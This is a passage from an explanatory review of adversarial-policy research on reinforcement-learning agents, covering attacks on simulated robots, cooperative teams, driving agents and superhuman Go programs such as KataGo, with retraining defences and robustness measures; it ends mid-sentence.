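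Another possibility is that the adversary, lying in a heap on the ground, is simply a good obstacle. To test this, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing its observation of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. They kept everything else the same, including the adversary.

| Runner | Games lost to a normal blocker | Games lost to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
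| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blind | 78% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it perform worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable by the adversary. If the adversary won by physically blocking the runner, it would have stopped a blind runner at least as well as a sighted one, so it must win through what the runner observes. An ideal reasoner would never do worse by seeing more, because it could always ignore the extra information.

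The results are also non-transitive. The adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blind runner, and the blind runner beats the adversary. This is surprising in a game that seems to test plain skill, and it is a problem for self-play, which works best when a player that beats its predecessors is also better against everyone else.

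Gleave and colleagues also recorded a victim's activations (the outputs of a network's internal units) while it played a normal opponent, fitted a probability model to them, and measured how likely activations from other games were under that model. Games against the adversary produced the least likely activations, so the adversary evidently pushes the network into states far from those it usually enters. This can't fully explain why the adversary wins, because random opponents produced activations that were only slightly more likely, yet they almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary seems to find the particular unusual states in which the runner falls over.

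The researchers expected an attack to be easier when the adversary controls more of the numbers that the victim observes, as some theories of adversarial images predict. The sumo results fit this prediction. A humanoid opponent supplies 24 joint positions and an ant only 15, and the attack worked much better on humanoids. But an ant has four legs and is presumably harder to topple, so either the number of observations or the body's stability could explain the difference.

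In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary clearly exploits a weakness in the runner. It can't block a runner that ignores it, and it learned to win in a small fraction of the runner's training time. The evidence from Go is similar. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that an adversary that beats KataGo more than 97% of the time loses easily to human amateurs. The sumo results give much weaker support for this kind of exploitation.

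### Retraining the runner, then attacking again

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this for the runner, the adversary's win rate fell from almost 90% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A runner trained against a random mixture of the two did better, but still lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, up from just under half before retraining.

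Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, and they beat the original runner too. They won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary could win without touching it. The researchers took some encouragement from this, because retraining seemed to have removed the runner's confusion and forced the attacker to rely on physical contact. Later work on Go examined in detail whether further rounds of retraining would remove the weakness.

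The result also bears on what counts as exploiting a weakness. Training rewards the adversary for winning, whether it confuses the victim or obstructs it, so each new adversary must be tested to determine which it does.

### Helping the adversary explore

An adversary that gets a reward only when it wins may learn nothing for a long time, as the malware agents of 2018 did when almost none of their edits succeeded. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, dealt with this through intrinsic motivation, which means extra reward for exploring. They called the attack IMAP and tried four bonuses:

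- for spreading play widely over the possible states;
- for reaching states far from any that earlier versions of the adversary had reached;
- for drawing the victim towards a chosen state, such as the one it started from;
- for behaving differently from earlier versions of the adversary.

To judge whether a state is new, the attack measures its distance to the nearest states in memory. The adversary maximises its normal objective plus the bonus times a weight $\tau_k$, where $k$ counts the training rounds. If the weight stayed high, the adversary might go on exploring when it should be winning. Zheng and colleagues therefore set

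$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\,(J_{k+1} - J_k),$$

where $J_k$ measures the adversary's success in round $k$ and $\eta$ is a step size. When success falls, $\lambda$ rises and the bonus counts for less.

When Zheng and colleagues reran the attack by Gleave and colleagues, it succeeded 59.64% of the time in You Shall Not Pass. The bonus for new states raised that rate to 83.91%. In Kick and Defend, it raised the rate from 47.02% to 56.96%. The benefit came from driving the victim into new states. When only the adversary's own states counted towards the bonus, the success rate in You Shall Not Pass was only about 60%.

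IMAP can also attack a victim's observations. A simulated walking robot normally earned a reward of 4,472. Random noise in its observations reduced that to 3,007, an earlier learned attack reduced it to 1,253, and IMAP reduced it to 895. The gains were smaller against walkers trained to resist such noise. For one of these, the earlier attack reduced the reward from 4,156 to 2,871, and the best version of IMAP reduced it to 2,740. Exploration helped most when the attacker's feedback was scarce. In a version of the walking task that scored only the final outcome, the earlier attack reduced the victim's score only from 0.95 to 0.85, while IMAP with the bonus for luring the victim towards a chosen state reduced it below zero. The same bonus had no effect on a different robot, so an attacker can't know in advance which bonus to use.

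The blocker that IMAP trained in You Shall Not Pass stayed on its feet and intercepted the runner, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a more natural skill. This may be a stronger attack, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden flaw in the runner, because a good blocker should also win often. The reported success rates can't distinguish such a flaw from good blocking, but the test with a blind runner would help to do so.

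In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) replaced the simple reward for winning with one written by a language model. In each of four rounds, the model proposed four reward functions, the researchers trained an adversary on each, and a second model chose the best as the starting point for the next round. They then trained the adversary further at the moments when a random action by the victim would do the most damage. The attack, called ARCS, succeeded 85% of the time in You Shall Not Pass. It succeeded 65% of the time in sumo, but the reward there was for standing firmly, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, which is close to rewarding ordinary good play.

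Comparing these attacks is harder than the papers suggest, because reruns of the original attack gave very different results.

| Attack in You Shall Not Pass | Who ran it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, best of five runs | Gleave and colleagues | 86% |
| Original attack | Zheng and colleagues | 59.64% |
| Original attack | Jiang and colleagues | 51% |
| IMAP | Zheng and colleagues | 83.91% |
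| ARCS | Jiang and colleagues | 85% |

Neither new attack did better than Gleave and colleagues' own figure. Part of the gap may come from choosing the best of five runs, which a real attacker could also do.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, extended adversarial policies to games in which one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. Their adversary is trained to raise its own reward and lower the victim's. Zheng and colleagues regard this as identical to the original attack when gains and losses match, as they should in You Shall Not Pass. Yet in their rerun, Jiang and colleagues measured success rates of 74% for this attack and 51% for the original. Details of the training code, or luck, can apparently change the success rate as much as a new method does.

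### One bad member of a team

In all these games, the victim is designed to play against an opponent. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied teams of agents trained to cooperate, with the attacker controlling one member. The other members' policies stayed fixed, and the attacker could not see their weights. The attacker could observe the whole environment while training the controlled agent, but during the attack that agent had only its own observations.

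The simplest approach is to reward the adversary for harming the team. Li and colleagues wanted it to mislead its teammates as well, so they needed a measure of influence. A common choice is mutual information, the extent to which the adversary's action $a$ helps to predict a teammate's next action $v$:

$$I(a; v) = H(v) - H(v \mid a).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Li and colleagues argue that an adversary can increase the mutual information by shrinking the second term. It adapts its own behaviour until its teammates' actions are easy to predict, without changing what they do. In their tests, attacks that rewarded mutual information often did worse than attacks with no influence reward.

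They dropped the second term and gave the adversary a target for each teammate:

1. A network watches the team play and learns to predict each teammate's next action.
2. A separate reinforcement learner picks, for every teammate, the action that would hurt the team most in the long run.
3. The adversary receives its usual reward plus a bonus when the predicted actions come close to those targets.
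4. The adversary and the learner that picks the targets train together, so that the targets stay within the adversary's power to bring about.

The attack did better than four earlier ones in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six tasks were battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and in the other six, separate agents controlled the joints of a robot. In a StarCraft battle of 10 soldiers against 11, the adversary's nine teammates split into groups that reached the enemy at different times. They also fired at scattered targets instead of concentrating fire on one enemy at a time, which is the standard way to win.

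Li and colleagues then tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the adversary drove away and the others gathered as usual, but under the new attack one robot left the group and joined the adversary. They ran each attack ten times, and the new one did better than all the earlier ones by a statistically significant margin.

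A team can also fail just because it has lost a useful member. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and reports that making a single team member act at random already causes far more failures. The objection applies to the raw damage figures but less to the comparison between attacks, because the team lost a member under every attack and still did worse under the new one. Losing a teammate also doesn't easily explain why the robot followed the adversary.

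In later work, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) attacked one agent and then the teammates that came to its aid. They found that teams trained against this attack became much more robust.

### Attackers on neither side

Peng and colleagues used attackers that were neither opponents nor teammates. In StarCraft these were neutral units, which share the map but take no part in the battle, and in a driving simulator they were other cars. The attacker could not see the victims' weights or rewards, or the whole state of the environment.

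The attackers were rewarded for two common ways a task can fail, damage to the victims and delay. Measuring either at every step would require a view of the whole map. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a network with a memory to estimate the reward at each step from what the attackers could see, so that its estimates for an episode added up to the reward for the actual outcome.

| Task | Victims' success without attack | Under attack |
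|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1 soldier against 1 | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, 1 large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, 8 soldiers against 8 | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of 10 | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, 3 victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Crossroads, 1 victim car | 72% | 28% |

Peng and colleagues' objection to the work on teams applies here too, because extra units might simply get in the way. Their comparison of reward functions partly addresses it. Neutral units trained with the traditional reward for adversarial policies lowered the victims' win rate by only about 20 points in the battle of eight soldiers and 15 points in the battle of mixed teams, so the mere presence of extra units can't account for most of the damage in those battles. In a harder battle, though, both rewards lowered the win rate by about 90 points.

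The driving results need more caution. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to games with a winner and a loser because, in a task like driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Three hostile cars at a crossroads can probably block or hit a perfect driver. A successful attack on a driving agent therefore shows that the attack does harm, but not that the victim made an avoidable mistake. In Jiang and colleagues' driving tests, the original adversarial-policy attack made victims fail in 27% to 33% of episodes, but in a separate experiment the victims failed in 39% to 43% while following their own policies. The two experiments may have used different traffic, but without a common baseline the success rates are weak evidence of the attack's effect.

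Peng and colleagues also retrained a StarCraft team against its attackers. The team's win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its win rate in ordinary battles fell from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games, performed better in a one-on-one battle between soldiers, where the victim won 82% of games under attack and 98% without. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the victim's win rate under attack fell to 38%.

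## How a weak player beats superhuman Go programs

Go is a clearer test than the robot and driving experiments, where it was often hard to tell whether an adversary had exposed a mistake or just played well. KataGo is much stronger than any human, so if it loses to a program that beginners can beat, KataGo must have made a mistake.

KataGo is much stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, beat it by two games to one in July 2026, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the result as the first official series win by a human under the match's conditions. Shin had said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Yet a strong amateur, using a method learned from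 an adversarial policy, has beaten a version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

### Exploitability and non-transitivity

Let $u(\alpha, \nu)$ be the attacker's average payoff when policy $\alpha$ plays the victim's policy $\nu$, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a zero-sum game the victim's payoff is $-u$. The value of the game is the most the attacker can guarantee against a perfect opponent:

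$$v^* = \max_\alpha \min_{\nu} u(\alpha, \nu).$$

The exploitability of a particular victim is what the best possible opponent wins beyond that:

$$E(\nu) = \max_\alpha u(\alpha, \nu) - v^*.$$

A policy that reaches this maximum is a best response to the victim.

In rock-paper-scissors, $v^*$ is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and so has an exploitability of 1. The player in the earlier example, who chose rock half the time, has an exploitability of 0.25. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because every opponent breaks even. Two such players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

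The value of Go is also 0 if the players take each colour equally often. An adversary that wins a share $w$ of its games then averages a score of $2w - 1$, so if it wins 97.3% of them, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

Non-transitivity means that three policies can beat one another in a circle:

$$u(A,B) > 0, \qquad u(B,C) > 0, \qquad u(C,A) > 0.$$

Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. A rating system with one number per player can't describe this, because paper would need a higher rating than rock, rock a higher rating than scissors, and scissors a higher rating than paper. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) calls a game cyclic if every policy breaks even when averaged over all the policies it could meet. Rock-paper-scissors fits that definition. Go doesn't, since a good player beats most others, but it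 can still contain cycles.

### The case for self-play

Besides the practical argument that self-play finds and fixes easy exploits during training, there is a theoretical one. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as Go.

Rock-paper-scissors, where the players move at the same time, has no such guarantee. If each new version of a program learns the best response to the last one, a version that always plays rock is followed by one that always plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, but the exploitability stays at 1. If each version instead learns the best response to the average of all earlier versions, that average converges to playing each option a third of the time.

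The simple form of self-play therefore relies on transitivity, and there was some reason to expect it among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that many games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of cycles among players of that skill. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at the upper end, so cycles should become rare as players approach perfection. *JiangJun* (2023) found this pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common at middling ratings and rarer at higher and lower ones.

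Neither argument guarantees that a real program is robust. The convergence proofs describe an idealised learner that eventually finds the right reply in every position, whereas KataGo's network learns from positions that arise in its own games. When both players are copies of one network, they share its misjudgements. If the network wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, the copy that owns the group won't defend it and the other copy won't attack it, so the mistake doesn't affect the result and training doesn't correct it.

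The width of the spinning top represents cycles among players of similar skill. A narrow tip means there are few cycles among the strongest players, but an adversary that is very poor by ordinary standards can still beat one particular champion. Wang and colleagues looked for such an adversary.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for every possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then looks ahead from the current position, adding one position at a time. The number of positions it examines per move, called visits, is the usual measure of search effort. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits.

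At each position $x$ in the tree, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + a\, p(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions examined after move $c$, $p(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $S$ is the number of positions examined so far in that part of the tree, and $a$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to positions with high estimated values, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have hardly been searched. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it models the opponent as a strong player.

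That assumption is wrong for an attacker who wants to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' adversarial tree search, the adversary uses the formula on its own turns but samples the victim's replies from the victim's policy head. Only this sampling step requires grey-box access.

Suppose the adversary is losing and considers a trap. If the victim answers correctly, the adversary loses and scores −1. Otherwise, it wins and scores 1. An ordinary search finds the correct answer and assigns the trap a value of −1. But if the victim's network gives that answer a probability of only 10%, the adversarial search assigns the trap a value of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8.

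The policy head predicts the victim's moves perfectly only when the victim plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a recursive version, which runs the victim's search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, this takes about 2.5 million network evaluations per move, so they used it sparingly.

As with the simulated robots, the adversary plays only against the fixed victim. Its network learns only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. The network starts from random weights and needs about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's does. At first the adversary loses almost every game, but it can still learn from the losses because it is trained with KataGo's method, which also teaches the network to predict details such as which player will end up owning each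 point.

The adversary trained against a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents so that it could win games early on. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary started against an early one and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. For the stronger of the two attacks, the curriculum then raised the final network's search visits in steps, from 1 to 131,072.

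### The passing attack

Go players take turns placing a stone on an empty point, trying to surround territory. A group of connected stones stays in play as long as it touches an empty point, known as a liberty. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

When two people finish a game, they usually agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that their owner could not have saved them, and remove those stones before counting. Programs need an automatic rule, and in these experiments a player keeps an area containing enemy stones only if the surrounding group would survive without any further defence.

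The first adversary exploited this difference. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo, playing without search, then passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and the scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring most of its territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. It predicted a lead of 134.5 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

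KataGo lost under the rules of the match because it passed too early. One could object that it had really won, since human players would have removed the scattered stones. Some people suggested that it passed because its developers had set it up to be polite to human opponents. Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched those features off, that the network receives the scoring rules as input, and that it had trained under these rules. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that games under close variants of these rules made up between a few percent and 20% of its training data. The mistake was about when to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well KataGo judges a fight.

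The attack is also easy to stop with a little search. When KataGo used only 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell from 99.9% to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary used the recursive search. At 32 visits the attack no longer worked. Without search, KataGo was weak enough that a program that placed stones at random as near to the edge as possible won 45% of its games when KataGo played black.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a rule that forbids passing until nothing can change the result. The passing adversary lost every game against the patched version. The rule created a small new weakness, because in some positions whoever moves first loses stones, and the patched KataGo cannot pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

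### The cyclic attack

Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo produced a very different strategy, which has nothing to do with scoring rules. A typical game goes like this:

1. The adversary builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
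4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it all at once.

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary built the inner group around move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. In most such games, its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

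The table gives results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move, except in the 8-visit row, where it used 200.

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | No search | 99.9% | 1,048 |
| Passing | 8 | 15% | not given |
| Cyclic | No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Cyclic | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
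| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten games it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and went back to the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. It had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. The adversary adapted by setting longer traps. Against a KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six against a KataGo with less search. In five positions from games against a KataGo with a million visits, KataGo did not find the saving move even with a billion visits.

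Training the passing adversary took 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics card, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 days, or 14%. It played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had in training, so most of that computing power went into running a victim that searches for a long time. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

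About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was winning by luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties, which only sometimes formed a ring. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The groups formed rings consistently only later in training, and the longer traps appeared near the end.

As the adversary improved against strong networks, it got worse against the weakest one in its curriculum. That network makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of those moves happen to save the ring.

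### Why rings confuse the network

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 article about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network may learn to pass a running total from stone to stone. That works for a group shaped like a branching tree. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round, and the network counts the same liberties again. If the total goes round twice, a ring with five liberties seems to have ten, and so seems safe.

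To avoid this, an algorithm would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu argues that training put little pressure on the network to learn such an algorithm, because large rings in any danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games.

The article questions whether this explanation is complete, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a surrounded group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that the misjudgement depends on the ring itself. Editing a misjudged position so that the ring no longer closes, while keeping the inner group surrounded, usually removes the misjudgement. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that changing a single stone to break a ring had little effect on the network's early layers but strongly changed two or three groups of units in layer 26.

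This is good evidence that the network responds to closed rings, but weaker evidence that double counting is the cause. Wu put the chance that this explanation is broadly right at just over 70%. A later result makes convolution look less important. *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wang and colleagues' website, reports that the attack also works against a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can pass information between distant points in one step. The rarity of rings in training data would explain why both kinds of network are vulnerable.

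### Beginners, experts and other programs

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points each time. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games over a month on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any novice, and novices beat the adversary. The last comparison is imperfect because the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. A better model of human play might have helped, but Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, because the adversary struggles even against versions of KataGo it hasn't trained on.

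The same handicap applied when the researchers ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but a beginner would have practically no chance of winning a game against either program. One of the researchers pointed out that anyone who beat the world's top human player in 3.5% of games would rank among the best 250 players.

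People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo built by someone outside the team and then the strongest program on the server. *Human games* records that the attack captured the ring even in the game Pelrine lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat anyone. Against Leela Zero, Pelrine won six of nine games at 4,096 visits and also won at 100,000.

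A human can probably do better than the adversary here because the strategy is simple enough to put into words and a person can adjust it when the opponent replies differently, whereas the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's moves. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The human games are also relevant to the objection that grey-box access is unrealistic. Finding the weakness took about a million games and constant access to KataGo's move probabilities, which the owner of a closed program would not provide, but using it required neither. An attacker could therefore look for a weakness in a public program and try it on a closed one with a similar design. Wang and colleagues also suggest making the attack fully black-box by training a network to imitate the victim's moves, but they expect this to need an enormous number of games. Imitating much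 simpler simulated robots had taken tens of millions of steps.

In the discussion of the 2023 article, one commenter also objected that it was misleading to say humans had beaten KataGo, because a computer search with a large budget had found the winning strategy. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time and still get the credit for winning. For the victim's security, it matters more that the search has to be run only once.

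### Approximate best response

Computing a program's exploitability exactly would require going through every possible game, which is infeasible because Go has roughly $10^{170}$ positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) instead trained an approximate best response, a policy that learns to beat one fixed opponent. Wang and colleagues took the same approach at about the same time. Like any trained adversary, such a policy gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a low estimate may only mean that the training went badly.

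The search also draws the opponent's replies from the opponent's own policy. It works for card games too, where the attacker can't see the opponent's hand. The search uses the opponent's past actions to calculate how likely each hand is, then samples hands from those probabilities. In small games where the attacker's best possible result can be computed exactly, the learned policy usually achieved at least 95% of it.

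In Go, the approximate best response played against two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, which ran at 800 visits per move and differed in how their value heads had learned. Version A won only 23% of its games against version B, yet the approximate best response won about 20% of its games against A and 40% against B. Someone choosing between the two versions on head-to-head results alone would have picked B, which appeared easier to exploit.

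That conclusion needs some caution, because these win rates are lower bounds and the first ones were far too low. When Timbers and colleagues trained a policy against AlphaZero with 1 visit and gradually increased AlphaZero's search to 800, the policy won around 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues give its win rate as 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits. If a better curriculum can raise the bound that much, the gap between win rates of 20% and 40% may reflect only which training run had progressed further.

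Poker has the same problem. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player Texas hold 'em, the learned policy won 1.259 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). An older, poker-specific method had won up to 4.02 big blinds per hand against the original Slumbot, once the method's designers limited it to passive play in the first two betting rounds. If the two versions of Slumbot are about equally exploitable, the policy trained with general-purpose learning won less than a third of what was possible.

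Both studies found that self-play had left strong Go programs open to exploitation. Wang and colleagues' evidence is more convincing because anyone can download KataGo and check the result, and because the program they attacked was clearly superhuman. Nobody outside DeepMind can test its copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits, DeepMind's AlphaZero plays between the level of the world's 300th-best human and slightly above the best.

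### Whether Go programs are unusually fragile

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit, but they accept that Go programs may be exceptionally vulnerable. The successes against other Go programs don't settle this, because Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo are too similar to count as three separate cases. All three combine a convolutional network with tree search and self-play, and Wu found that the first two misjudge rings just as KataGo does.

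Go programs have had other blind spots too. One is the ladder, a chasing sequence that beginners learn early. Programs often misjudge it because the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away, so KataGo's developers added a hand-written routine that works out ladders for the network. They also added code that counts liberties and fed the network examples of one notoriously complicated opening. None of these flaws had let anyone beat a top program consistently. Board size may also contribute to the vulnerability, since the cyclic attack needs room for a ring and won no games on boards smaller than 12 by 12.

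*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence from a very different game, the fighting game Street Fighter. The researchers trained policies by several methods, then used PPO to train an opponent against each one. Two of the methods were meant to prevent the cycles that occur in simple self-play: league training, which keeps a pool of varied opponents, and a method that repeatedly trains a reply to a mixture of earlier policies. Both made the policies harder to exploit than training against a fixed computer opponent, but every policy still lost more than half its games to the PPO opponent trained against it.

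Winning more than half of the games is a much weaker result than winning 97%. Fighting games are also more like rock-paper-scissors than Go is, because both players act at once. The attackers may also just have become good at Street Fighter. A closer parallel to KataGo would be a superhuman program in another game that loses to an adversary any beginner can beat. Neither the poker nor the Street Fighter experiments tested for that.

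## Whether retraining the victim removes the weakness

Retraining a victim on the attack that beat it usually stops that particular attack. The hopeful view is that a developer can keep finding attacks and training on them until none is left.

Repeated retraining works only if the attacker eventually runs out of attacks. Suppose a program has 1,000 weaknesses, and each round of retraining fixes only the one the attacker found. After nine rounds, 991 are left. If each round instead halves the number of weaknesses, only about two are left. So unless there are few weaknesses to begin with, the success of retraining depends on generalisation, meaning how far training on one attack protects against others. The malware detectors retrained on only half of the edits generalised badly.

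Go programs ought to be easier to make robust. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and four co-authors point out that these programs already play far better than people and that an attacker is limited to legal moves. Learning to beat an attacker also doesn't conflict with learning to play well, as it may in image classification. The known weakness, in which KataGo lets an adversary surround and capture a ring of its stones, is simple enough to explain to a novice.

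### KataGo's own retraining

Wu has trained KataGo against the ring attack since December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which the attack was already under way. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found new kinds of ring.

By May 2023, retraining had stopped the original adversary. KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on Wang and colleagues' website. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the new network. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

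Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on two later networks.

| KataGo network | Ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Each row uses a different adversary, and the researchers put different amounts of effort into them, so the table doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat after May 2023. The adversary in the last row also did better than its predecessor against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, so it had probably found a better attack. But there is no sign that the attacks are running out.

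The adversary in the third row built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, so the adversary had to specialise. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, but the next adversary built larger rings.

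### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had converged on a ring strategy, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned what they call the gift attack.

KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones and then has to capture one back. Go's superko rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary arranges the stones so that the delay revives one of its dead groups. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which this network becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

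In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. Its first gift, at move 206, was harmless, but a gift at move 344 revived one group, and another at move 366 lost KataGo the game.

A KataGo developer offered an explanation in the discussion below *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. The exact form of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape used in the attack is usually harmless in ordinary games. The network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the rule changes, so it has apparently learned to ignore the rule even where it matters.

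The loss that the gift attack sets up is only two or three moves away, so search finds it much more easily than the danger to a ring. The attack's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten KataGo with the ring attack, could carry out the gift attack only when KataGo used no search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. Adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training reduced the adversary's win rate at 512 visits from 91% to zero in 200 games.

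### What would count as robust

Most of these adversaries did worse than the original adversary did against KataGo before retraining, so whether retraining worked depends on the standard for success, and Tseng and colleagues propose three.

Human robustness means that the program makes no game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. In the formal version, an all-knowing observer picks moments for a player of ordinary skill to take over from the program. The program fails if that player, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. "Deliberately" matters because some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to protect them from certain traps, and they would lose that protection as they improved.

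Training-compute robustness is the cost of training a successful adversary. For a victim $\nu$ and a failure level $p$, it can be written as

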